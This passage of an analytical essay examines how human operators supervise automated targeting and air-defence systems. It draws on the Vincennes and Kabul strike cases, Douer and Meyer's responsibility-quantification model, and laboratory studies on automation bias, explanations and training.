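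| Four large wall screens | Position, course and speed, plus labels typed by the crew, but no live altitude |
| Voice reports over the ship's internal network | An F-14, and in the last minute a falling altitude |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had pointed the transponder display at the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area the display received signals from did not move with the airliner. For almost 90 seconds, that area stayed near the airfield, where a parked military aircraft could have answered. The weather that day could have carried the signal as far as the ship. The tracking system never attached the military code to the airliner.

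The operator announced an F-14, and someone typed that label onto the track on the large screens. From then on, officers who looked at the screens saw the typed "F-14" beside the airliner's position and speed, which came from radar.

The report of a descent is harder to explain. It came mainly from the sailor serving as tactical information coordinator, whose readout should have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress distorts new information to fit what they expect. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that the sailor may have mixed up range and altitude on the readout, or called out falling ranges that others heard as altitudes.

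Rogers's air warfare adviser passed the report on without checking it against the readout at his own position. He said later that he had worked with these people and "had no reason to doubt them". The investigators could not recover what Rogers and the adviser had selected on their consoles, so they knew what information the ship held but not exactly what the two men's consoles displayed.

Several sailors also misremembered the aircraft's altitude as about 7,800 feet. It was at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell toward the water. The Pentagon's first public account had the same error. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, the country's top military officer, first described an aircraft diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

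Some people had doubts before the Vincennes fired. One of its officers stood up and said the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the remark. The captain of the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship.

Aegis gave the crew no recommendation against firing, so "overriding the machine" is too strong a description of what they did. The system was not designed to identify types of aircraft. The mistake also began with the crew trusting one stray reading from an instrument, the transponder display. They then relied on what they heard from each other instead of the readouts that showed the aircraft climbing.

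Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's tracking data. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching, was not answering warnings, and was low enough to attack even while climbing. All three served in the military whose ship had fired, and all defended the captain's decision. But the ship's tapes showed the aircraft climbing, and crew members on the Sides also reported that it was.

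A rule to trust the system would have given the Vincennes crew a better chance of sparing the airliner, but it contributed to the deaths of the Tornado crew. Neither that rule nor a rule to distrust the system helps unless the operator can tell which information is wrong. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was in small text on the consoles, while the wrong label was on the largest screens in the room.

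Crews still make such mistakes. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and nearly hit a second during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes both incidents to many problems, some of them systemic.

### Eight hours over Kabul

Patriot and Aegis crews had minutes at most and relied on symbols and numbers, whereas the crews who followed a white Toyota through Kabul on 29 August 2021 had live video and most of a day.

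Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. American intelligence expected another attack, possibly using a white Toyota Corolla. Reaper drone crews began following a white Corolla after it stopped at a building they linked to the group, and watched it for about eight hours. They saw the driver pick up other men, collect a bag and load containers into the car. Late in the afternoon it pulled into the courtyard of a house near the airport. A Reaper fired a Hellfire missile, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

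The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. He had been giving colleagues lifts, and New York Times reporters found that the containers held water he was taking home. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, first called the strike "righteous". Officials pointed to a second explosion as evidence of a bomb, though investigators later thought it was probably a gas tank. In mid-September, after the reporting, the Pentagon admitted that it had killed the wrong people.

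Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Once the team had decided that the car belonged to an attacker, they saw each ordinary errand as preparation for an attack. The video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time but visible to someone looking for it.

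According to public accounts of the strike, people rather than software chose the car and interpreted the driver's actions. An autopilot may have kept the drone circling, but that did not contribute to the mistake. As on the Vincennes, people settled on an identification early and interpreted later evidence as supporting it.

The crews' extra time did not give them an independent check, because the same team interpreted all eight hours of video under the same assumption. A call to the aid organization might have settled the question in minutes, if anyone had known who owned the building. The force was also afraid of being too late, and people who think a car may explode at any moment have little time to decide, even if they have watched it for hours.

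### A Ranger's mistake and the case for human judgment

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, describes a mistake of this kind on the ground. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains in August 2009, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing on the platoon. Snipers using powerful scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

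Ramos nonetheless argues that software should inform the decision but not make it. Software compares patterns of pixels with patterns it has learned, Ramos says, while a soldier has to work out what someone intends. A child crouching by a road, for example, might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos says software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake in 2009.

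The firefight shows the value of a source that disagrees, which neither Ramos nor the team in Kabul had. It is weaker evidence for Ramos's claim that people should keep the decision. Human judgment failed there despite good people and good equipment, as it did in Kabul, where the team spent hours inferring intent from behaviour. To support the claim, Ramos needs evidence that software would do worse in the same conditions, and one soldier's mistake can't provide it.

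Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, and describes the sky as uncluttered and predictable. The Patriot and Vincennes cases are hard to reconcile with that. Three aircraft on ordinary flights, returning to a base or ship or travelling between two airports, were misidentified despite some of the best radar systems in the world. How cluttered a place is depends on what else is there at the time, such as airliners over a naval battle or friendly jets returning past a missile battery.

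Another argument for human decisions is that someone can then be held responsible, though the military may still decide that nobody did anything wrong. Ramos immediately accepted responsibility for the order to fire. In the official cases, however, Crist gave the Vincennes's air warfare adviser a mild letter of censure, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted over the F/A-18, and in December 2021 the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone for Kabul.

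### The errors nobody investigated

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). Nine stopped ballistic missiles, and two (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft. That share alarmed the Army enough to commission Hawley's study, but 11 engagements are too few to establish a rate. If they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

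The share also depends on whether one counts shots or flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the invasion, so Patriot destroyed roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights, though many of those flights never came near a battery. The rate per flight measures the risk to a pilot rather than how often a shot was wrong.

Neither figure shows how good the supervisors were, because nobody counted the errors they stopped. If Patriot mislabelled 200 friendly aircraft and its crews caught 198 of the errors, or 99%, two aircraft would be shot down. Two would also be shot down if Patriot mislabelled only two and the crews caught neither error.

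Some deaths are also more likely to be investigated than others. An allied air force wanted to know what had happened to its crew, an airliner's disappearance was impossible to hide, and reporters could reach the house in Kabul. When a strike kills the wrong people in a place that journalists and investigators can't visit, the military may record it as a success, as it first did in Kabul.

These cases still show that supervision can fail because trained people will fire on a false label or believe a colleague over a correct readout. But they can't show whether people catch more errors under direct control than under supervisory control, because Kabul is only one strike and the team there had a different job from a Patriot crew.

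Patriot and Aegis crews also have less time than most drone crews, who can often postpone a strike. An air defence crew that fires at a false target may have had no time to find out more. That excuse is weaker for the Kabul strike, and weaker still for planned strikes like the one on the school in Minab.

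## How much the human decision changes the outcome

Combat investigations look at decisions that went wrong, so they can't show how much difference operators make in general. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2018) propose a way to calculate this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Their measure, called causal responsibility, is the share of the outcome that comes from the person rather than the machine, on a scale from 0 to 1. Douer and Meyer distinguish it from the duties that an employer assigns to someone.

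The researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre imagine an operator who sits in a closed room and presses a button to authorize a shot whenever a light comes on. The operator approves every shot, but the human share is zero, the bottom of the scale, because anyone who knew when the light came on could list all the shots without asking the operator. An operator who decided without regard to the light would have a share of 1, the top of the scale.

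### Calculating the share

The calculation uses *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is before anyone learns it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, the most that an event with two possible results can have. If only one contact in a hundred ends in a strike, someone who always guesses "no strike" will nearly always be right, and the entropy is only 0.08 bits. The human share compares two such uncertainties:

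human share = uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows the machine's label ÷ total uncertainty about the outcome

Suppose software labels half of all contacts as targets, and the operator is equally likely to follow either label. Half of the contacts then end in a strike, so the total uncertainty about whether a contact is struck is one bit. If the operator follows the label 80% of the time, the uncertainty remaining once the label is known is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits.

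| How often the operator follows the label | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

The share can be larger than the percentage of labels that the operator overrules. An operator who overrules 5% of them has a share of 0.29, because nobody could have predicted those decisions from the labels. The share also depends on how often the software labels a contact as a target. If it does so for only a tenth of contacts and the operator still overrules 5% of each kind of label, the share rises to 0.49, because nearly a third of the strikes now hit contacts that the software had cleared.

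The formula measures the operator's independence but not the quality of the operator's decisions, so an operator who tossed a coin for every contact would get the maximum score of 1. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their calculations by assuming an ideal operator, who knows how reliable the machine is and weighs its label correctly.

### Detection sensitivity

How often an ideal operator should overrule the machine depends on how well each can tell targets from everything else. This ability is called *detection sensitivity*, or d′. Suppose an observer scores every vehicle on how much it looks like a missile launcher. Launchers score higher on average, but some trucks outscore some launchers, so the scores form two overlapping bell curves, one for launchers and one for other vehicles. d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide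 and the observer can only guess.

An observer with a sensitivity of 1 who draws the line halfway between the peaks recognizes 69% of launchers and mistakes 31% of trucks for launchers. With a sensitivity of 2.3, the figures are 87% and 13%. Lowering the line catches more launchers but also mistakes more trucks for launchers, so the best place for it depends on how common launchers are and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

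Douer and Meyer calculated the human share for many combinations of human and machine, in a setting where one contact in five was a target. When the machine's sensitivity was more than double the human's, the human share fell below 20%, and beyond three times it was close to zero. When the human was three times as sensitive as the machine, the share was close to 100%. When the two were equally sensitive, the share was between 40% and 60% if both were good and between 60% and 80% if both were poor, because advice from a poor machine adds little even to a poor human's judgment.

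The operator in these calculations can overrule any label. The share still shrinks, because an ideal operator with weak evidence has little reason to disagree with a machine that has strong evidence.

The human share can rise when the operator and the machine's designers have different priorities. When the machine was three times as sensitive but its designers weighed mistakes very differently from the operator, the human share rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. For example, designers who fear missing a launcher might set the software to flag every doubtful vehicle, and an operator who fears hitting a bus would then reject many of its labels.

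The model can overstate the operator's contribution because it has the human and the machine judge a contact by unrelated features, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signal. In practice, someone reviewing a strike often looks at the same picture the software used.

### Why approving and vetoing come out equal

Management by consent and management by exception give the same human share in this model because, under both, the operator considers the contact and the machine's label, then decides whether to strike, and that decision always takes effect. The formula does not depend on whether the operator must press a button to strike or to prevent a strike.

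Douer and Meyer point out that the result holds only if time is ignored. With a deadline, some contacts go unanswered, and the system then does not strike under consent but acts on the label under exception. If the operator who follows 95% of labels fails to answer a random 30% of contacts, the human share changes from 0.29 under both arrangements to 0.61 under consent and 0.22 under exception.

The fall to 0.22 makes sense, because the machine now decides more cases alone. The rise to 0.61 is misleading. The operator makes fewer decisions than before, but the formula counts every missed proposal as a human contribution because nobody could have predicted the miss from the label. A high share calculated from real strike records could therefore mean operators were thinking independently or that they were too busy to answer.

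### What people did in the laboratory

Real operators are not ideal, so Douer and Meyer compared the model's predictions with what people did and how much they felt they had contributed (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019).

Sixty students in Tel Aviv played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. The researchers varied how much the lengths of defective and sound items overlapped, so that half of the students had a sensitivity of 1 and the other half 2.3. A red or green light showed whether an automatic classifier had classified the item as defective or sound. Each student judged 100 items with a poor classifier and 100 with a good one, learning after each item whether the answer was right. The researchers used the first 50 items with each classifier as practice. Students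 lost two points for accepting a defective item and one for rejecting a sound one.

| Student's sensitivity | Classifier's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share | Contribution students felt (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model predicted the order of the four results correctly and came within 13 percentage points on three of them. Its prediction was far off for weak judges using a good classifier, the combination most like an operator supervising advanced targeting software. An ideal student in that group would have overruled the light once or twice in 100 items, but the real students did so about ten times.

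The students' extra independence made the results worse. Student and classifier together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, but the classifier alone reached 2.3, so these students would have done better by copying the light every time. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students overestimated their own ability, despite constant feedback. In other experiments, people followed advice that was no better than chance, so people sometimes trust advice too much and sometimes too little.

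In a second experiment, 30 students with a sensitivity of 1 used two classifiers that both had a sensitivity of 2.3. One was set to miss very few defects. It flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of sound ones, so the students had to work out which flagged items were actually defective. The model predicted a human share of 73% with this classifier, and the measured share was 85%. With the other classifier, the students' share was again much larger than predicted, at 43% instead of 12%.

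The students' sense of their own contribution rose and fell with their measured share, but it depended more on how good they thought the classifier was. If this holds for weapons, an operator might feel less responsible for a strike because the software has a good reputation. However, most of the participants were engineering students judging rectangles, and they were reliably told whether they were correct two seconds after each decision, which soldiers approving strikes are not.

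### Errors caught and sound proposals blocked

Douer and Meyer warn that organizations may keep a human in the loop merely to satisfy a rule, even though that person has no real effect on what the system does. A small human share in determining the outcome can be a sign of this, but it does not prove that the operator is useless. Finding out requires counting the errors the operator stops.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, treats checking as another detection task, in which the checker tries to flag errors and leave the rest alone. Suppose software examines 2,000 contacts and proposes strikes on 1,000 of them, 100 of them wrongly, and an operator reviews only the proposals. One operator has a sensitivity of 1 in telling wrong proposals from sound ones, and another has 2.3. Each could set the threshold for denying a proposal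 halfway between the peaks for sound and wrong proposals, or high enough to block only 1% of the sound ones.

| Operator | Wrong strikes stopped, of 100 | Sound strikes blocked, of 900 | Total denials | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled, halfway line | 69 | 279 | 348 | 0.51 |
| More skilled, halfway line | 87 | 117 | 204 | 0.38 |
| Less skilled, rarely denies | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0.07 |
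| More skilled, rarely denies | 49 | 9 | 58 | 0.16 |

Among these four operators, a larger share does not mean a better check. The skilled operator who rarely denies a proposal has a share of 0.16 but stops about half of the wrong strikes and blocks only nine sound ones. The less skilled operator with the halfway line has the largest share but blocks four sound strikes for each wrong one stopped.

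Stopping half of the wrong strikes may still not be enough. The same paper gives the standard rule for how strong the evidence should be before a checker steps in. Leaving out any credit for correct decisions, it comes to this:

evidence needed = (number of sound proposals ÷ number of wrong ones) × (harm of blocking a sound one ÷ harm of approving a wrong one)

"Evidence" here means how many times more likely the operator would be to see this picture if the proposal were wrong than if it were sound. There are nine sound proposals for each wrong one, so if a wrong strike is nine times as harmful as a lost sound one, the operator should deny when the evidence is above 1, which is the halfway line. The skilled operator who denies only 58 proposals requires evidence of about 15. That would be right only if killing the wrong people did less harm than letting a real target escape.

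The same reluctance could be reasonable with better software. If only one proposal in 1,000 were wrong and the harms stayed the same, the operator should deny a proposal only on evidence at least 111 times as likely to appear if the proposal is wrong as if it is right. A low share can therefore result from either excellent software or a negligent operator, and the share alone is not enough to tell which.

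An operator who denies strikes only on strong evidence will stop the most obvious errors, which are not necessarily the worst ones. Striking an ambulance under camouflage netting is just as terrible as striking a school bus with children climbing out of it, but the error is much harder to spot.

### One decision can differ from the average

An average over thousands of contacts does not show how much the human and the machine each contributed to a particular strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) works through a case in which the human is worse than the machine at identifying signals, with a sensitivity of 1.5 compared with 2.0. One contact in five is a real signal. The machine classifies this contact as a signal, which alone would make the probability that it is real 72%. But the human has seen strong evidence against this,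 which alone would make the probability 1%.

Combining both sources correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to the human's estimate than to the machine's. By Douer and Meyer's measure of that distance, the human supplied 79% of the information behind the decision. A person who seldom adds anything can therefore be decisive when they see something the machine did not.

In this example the human rejects the contact, which turns out to be a signal. Douer and Meyer still rate the decision as entirely reasonable, because rejecting had by far the better expected result given what the human knew. They would therefore have investigators assess how much the human contributed and, separately, how reasonable the choice was at the time. That separate assessment of the choice would also have helped the crews in the combat cases, because investigators judged them knowing how each shot had ended. Both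 assessments require a record of what the operator saw, and the Vincennes investigators had only a partial one.

### Blame without influence

An operator may have almost no effect on what a system does and still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to AI products sold with a human in the loop. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous medicine, people blame the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake.

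*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an example from an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control room operator starts flushing it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails, and flushing the tank ruins the milk inside. But the alerts are so reliable that even the ones the operator suspects are false turn out to be right 99.8% of the time. Checking a tank costs 750 shekels in lost production, whereas flushing it on a suspect alert costs about 11 shekels on average. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, which makes the operator's calculated share of responsibility zero.

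The researchers described possible accidents to five employees. In the first, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker blamed the operator. The fifth employee, a control room operator, thought the operator in the accident bore little responsibility. In another accident, an operator doubted an alert, went to check and found it was correct. Three of the five still held that operator responsible for the delay.

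The researchers acknowledge that five answers are anecdotal. The managers also had a point about the ruined milk. The shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours, so a quick call would have shown that the alert was false. The calculation gives zero partly because it allows the operator only two choices, to flush the tank or to walk over and look.

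Larger studies found a similar tendency to blame people who had no control. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments in which 2,668 participants judged accidents where a car injured a pedestrian. They held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than passengers in ordinary taxis, although neither group was driving. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) found that people shifted responsibility for a team's error from the AI to the human, even when they were that human.

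In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found no such bias. In three studies with 628 participants, some involving military decisions, people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. This may explain how a crumple zone forms. If the rules require an operator to verify every target, each wrong strike looks as if the operator broke the rules, even when nobody could have spotted the error in the time available.

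The American military punished hardly anyone for the Patriot, Vincennes and Kabul mistakes, so these cases do not fit the crumple zone well. They are closer to the opposite danger, in which nobody is held responsible. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that leaders may use software as "moral insulation", because confidence scores and procedures can make a killing feel technically authorized instead of personally chosen. An approval button can let a commander use the software to justify a strike and then blame the operator afterward.

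*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI programming tools, draws on research into meaningful human control to recommend that people be responsible for an outcome only to the extent that they have the ability and authority to control it. They need the authority to stop an action, the relevant information, tools to change what happens, and time to use them. When someone lacks these, the organization should move the responsibility to whoever has them. Applied to drones, this rule would place much of the responsibility for an error missed in a rushed review on the officer who set the number of targets and reviewers.

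## Design and training that improve the check

Engineers can change what an operator sees before approving a strike, and trainers can change what the operator expects of the software. Researchers have mostly studied one design change, having the software explain its advice. Explanations more reliably help people accept good advice than reject bad advice.

### Giving a reason for each suggestion

The US Army Research Laboratory tested explanations with RoboLeader, a program that manages a team of robots for one supervisor. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments, each with 60 students and local residents in Florida.

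Each participant supervised a convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. When the convoy neared a possible danger, RoboLeader suggested a detour, which the participant accepted or rejected. Participants also searched camera pictures for enemies and answered questions from a simulated commander. RoboLeader made 18 suggestions over three half-hour missions, and six were wrong. The commander's messages contained the information participants needed to spot the wrong ones, such as news that a danger had cleared.

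One version of RoboLeader suggested a detour without explanation. Another added a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and a third also gave the age of the report in hours. In the first experiment, the map showed dangers only on the original route. In the second, it showed dangers on the detour too, and the reasons included how RoboLeader had weighed each danger.

| Map and message | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | Sound suggestions rejected, of 12 | Seconds to decide when RoboLeader was wrong |
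|---|---|---|---|
| Original route, no reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 7.6 |
| Original route, reason | 1.15 | 1.10 | 7.2 |
| Original route, reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 7.9 |
| Both routes, no reason | 1.00 | 3.75 | 11.1 |
| Both routes, reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 11.5 |
| Both routes, reason and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 12.3 |

In the first experiment, a one-line reason cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds and took no extra time. It probably helped by giving participants something to check. Someone who reads "possible roadside bomb" can recall the commander's message that the bomb is gone.

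Adding the report's age undid most of the improvement. Nobody had told participants how to use the age, and Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity led them to defer to RoboLeader. For example, a four-hour-old report of fog is probably out of date, but one of a bomb may not be. In the second experiment, the type of message made no significant difference to how many wrong suggestions people accepted.

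Participants in the first experiment did best when shown only the reason, but they rated that version lowest for trust and usability. A force that chose displays based on operators' preferences could pick a worse one.

### When an explanation replaces the check

Australian researchers have run a series of experiments in which people choose one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. Software recommends one after comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle. The fuller version of the display includes graphs that show how the software calculated each score, so a careful reader can see, for example, that it left out rain.

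In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission. The software was wrong a quarter of the time. With the fuller display, students accepted more of the good advice and decided faster, but did not reject more of the bad advice, even though the graphs showed the mistakes. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) pools six experiments of this kind and finds the same pattern, along with a stronger tendency to agree with the software.

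Other studies are more encouraging. A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, includes work in which explanations helped people both accept good proposals and reject bad ones, as RoboLeader's one-line reason did. The results may differ partly because comparing a phrase with a message is easier than checking the sums behind three graphs.

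Explanations can also discourage people from checking for themselves. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023), participants could verify the software's advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. They checked more often when more money was at stake. They checked less often when the advice came with more explanation, and the added explanation did not make their decisions more accurate.

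Supervising several drones leaves operators even less time to read explanations. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021), 78 online workers watched 90-second videos of search drones that explained their own actions. When two events happened at once, 64% of viewers understood both with short explanations and 48% with detailed ones. Only about a fifth looked at the video from both drones.

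In one video, a drone mistook an object for a person and began tracking it. Viewers correctly answered 23% of questions about the situation, compared with 62.5% for a video in which a drone correctly reported mist. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. But no group watched the same videos without explanations, and in ten comments viewers complained that objects in the first video were hard to recognize. The picture may have misled people as much as the explanation did.

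Explanations still help when time is short, but they don't make up for the lost time. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to judge the software's choice of vehicle. People used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds, and a fuller explanation did not offset the loss.

### Information from another source

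Software that mislabels a truck may also give a convincing reason for the label, whereas a separate source can contradict it.

The RoboLeader experiments suggest that showing people more information on the map helps them reject wrong suggestions. When RoboLeader gave no reasons, the two experiments differed only in how much the map showed. People who could see dangers on both routes accepted an average of 1.0 wrong suggestions, compared with 3.25 for those who could not, and took 3.5 seconds longer to decide.

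They also rejected many more sound suggestions, 3.75 instead of 0.85. Overall they made slightly fewer correct decisions, though that difference could be due to chance. A map that shows dangers on the detour gives people more reasons to refuse the detour, including bad ones. On these figures, the extra information is worth having if accepting a wrong suggestion does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, which is easily true when the mistake means striking the wrong people. However, the researchers recruited the groups for separate experiments, so differences between the participants may explain part of the result.

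A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Two cameras may both miss a launcher under a camouflage net, while a radar might detect it.

When an operator has only a short time to check, such as the 12 seconds in the missile example, the second source has to be available before the alarm. Designers can save the operator time by putting that source's reading next to the software's label. The large screens on the Vincennes did not show the airliner's altitude this way.

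### Judging before the software answers

The operator can also be an independent source by making a judgment before seeing the software's. For example, an analyst could record "truck, probably civilian" before seeing the software's label, "launcher". If the two disagree, someone looks again.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared showing people an AI's advice before and after they gave their own answer. In the larger of its two experiments, 316 people chose medicines for imaginary aliens by solving logic puzzles. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's answer first worked faster but relied on it too much. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that answering before seeing the advice reduces overreliance, but that experts who have already put effort into an answer may then pay too little attention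 to good advice.

Some people were more likely than others to follow wrong advice, and their behaviour in the first half of a session predicted their behaviour in the second. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that answering before seeing the advice could help these people in particular by slowing them down. If a force recorded which advice each reviewer accepted and whether the advice was right, it could use the slower method only for reviewers who need it.

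Removing the recommendation altogether has a bigger drawback. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people without a recommendation seemed to study the other information harder, but decided more slowly and less accurately.

Analysts can't judge thousands of satellite pictures before the software does, because the software is used to search them. It could still mark an object and withhold the label until the analyst has judged what it is, though the mark itself would suggest that something is there. This would add a few seconds for each object, which a reviewer of planned strikes can usually spare but an air defence crew often can't.

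### Taking a task back

With adjustable automation, the operator delegates a specific task, such as searching a river bank, and can take it back while software continues with the rest. Pilots of NATO's RQ-4D already do this when they disable the automatic go-around in icy conditions but leave the landing to the computer. In principle, this lets the operator do the tasks that the software is likely to get wrong.

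This depends on the operator recognizing which tasks those are. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested a related choice by letting students decide for each mission how much the software should explain. The 73 students in one experiment asked for the fuller explanation on 39% of missions, and the 88 in another did so on 43%. In the first experiment, students asked mainly when a mission looked difficult, and higher stakes did not change how often they asked. Having the choice did not make students more accurate than a fixed display did.

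These students controlled an explanation, not a vehicle, so the result is only indirect evidence about delegation. It does suggest a weakness, because an operator has no reason to take the task back when something that looks like an obvious launcher is wrongly labeled as one.

Taking over also requires quick controls and a clear display of what the software is doing, which Predator and Hunter crews did not always have. For tasks where seconds matter, the crew should decide before the mission who does what, and should be able to reverse that decision with one action.

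### Practising with failures

Trainers could plant false labels in exercises and then show crews what evidence would have exposed each one. This would give crews the practice with system errors that Patriot crews lacked. It takes no extra time during a real attack, so it could help even when the deadline leaves no time for a longer check.

Seeing the software fail may not be enough, however. According to the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, people who saw a robot make an error trusted it less than people who saw none. They also stayed less confident in their own ratings of its reliability, even if it made no more errors. Such a crew might reject good and bad proposals alike. Trainers therefore have to teach crews the conditions in which the software fails, such as snow or a view of a vehicle from directly above.

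General warnings don't seem to help either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), people whose trust was inappropriate got a software message to take their time and check the display carefully. They used the automated advice no more accurately than people who got no such message, perhaps because the message didn't include where to look.

More specific information about accuracy has had mixed results. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, about half the students saw each recommendation labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident and knew that the labels meant 90% and 60%. They rejected more advice when confidence was lower, but they rejected good advice as well as bad, so overall they did no better than the others.

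The same paper describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) in which confidence information did help pilots deal with ice in flight. The low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could usually do well by rejecting it. Advice that is right 60% of the time is harder to use, because a person who rejects all of it will be wrong more often than right.

A statement of tested accuracy should therefore separate the conditions in which operators should normally follow the software from those in which they shouldn't. For example, "95% in clear weather, 40% in snow" is more useful than "90% overall" and less likely to make a crew trust the software too much in winter.

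People may not check reliable software even when they have accurate figures for its reliability. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes an experiment in which participants knew the software's reliability before each set of missions. Fuller explanations helped them reject wrong advice from the less reliable software, but not from the more reliable software.

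The West Point study compared cadets with civilians and did not test a training course, so it is weaker evidence for training than the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) suggests.

### What a few more seconds buy

Militaries often object that a slower check gives up the speed they bought the software for. The RoboLeader results allow a rough estimate of the delay. With the fuller map and no reasons, people accepted 17% of wrong suggestions instead of 54%, and took 3.5 seconds longer. For a force reviewing 1,000 proposed strikes a day, 3.5 seconds on each would add just under an hour of work. A one-line reason might add no time.

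Rejecting sound proposals is a bigger problem. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers behave as the RoboLeader participants did. With the extra information, they would stop about 19 more wrong strikes but also block about 230 more sound ones. The force could send those 230 to a second reviewer for ten minutes each, which would take about 38 hours of work, or an eight-hour shift for five people. Some vehicles would drive away before the second review ended.

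These numbers are only illustrative, since RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time and people would probably reject fewer suggestions from better software. The simulation also paused while participants decided, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would hold under a hard deadline. Still, the objection is weak when a planned strike takes a few seconds longer, and much stronger for air defence, where those seconds may be all the operator has.

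### Who has tested these remedies

Almost all of this evidence comes from students, local residents and online volunteers. The main exceptions are McGuirl and Sarter's test of confidence information on pilots and the studies of experts cited in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. Those experts worked in fields such as nuclear plant control and ship navigation, and the studies generally found that explanations improved performance. None of the experiments described here tested a remedy on serving drone crews approving strikes.

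Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also showed their videos to seven people with drone experience, including pilots, developers and researchers. When the explanations were short, six of the seven followed what two drones were doing at once, a higher share than among the online workers. But when the single drone mistook an object for a person, five of them accepted the identification.

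## What governments require of the person who approves

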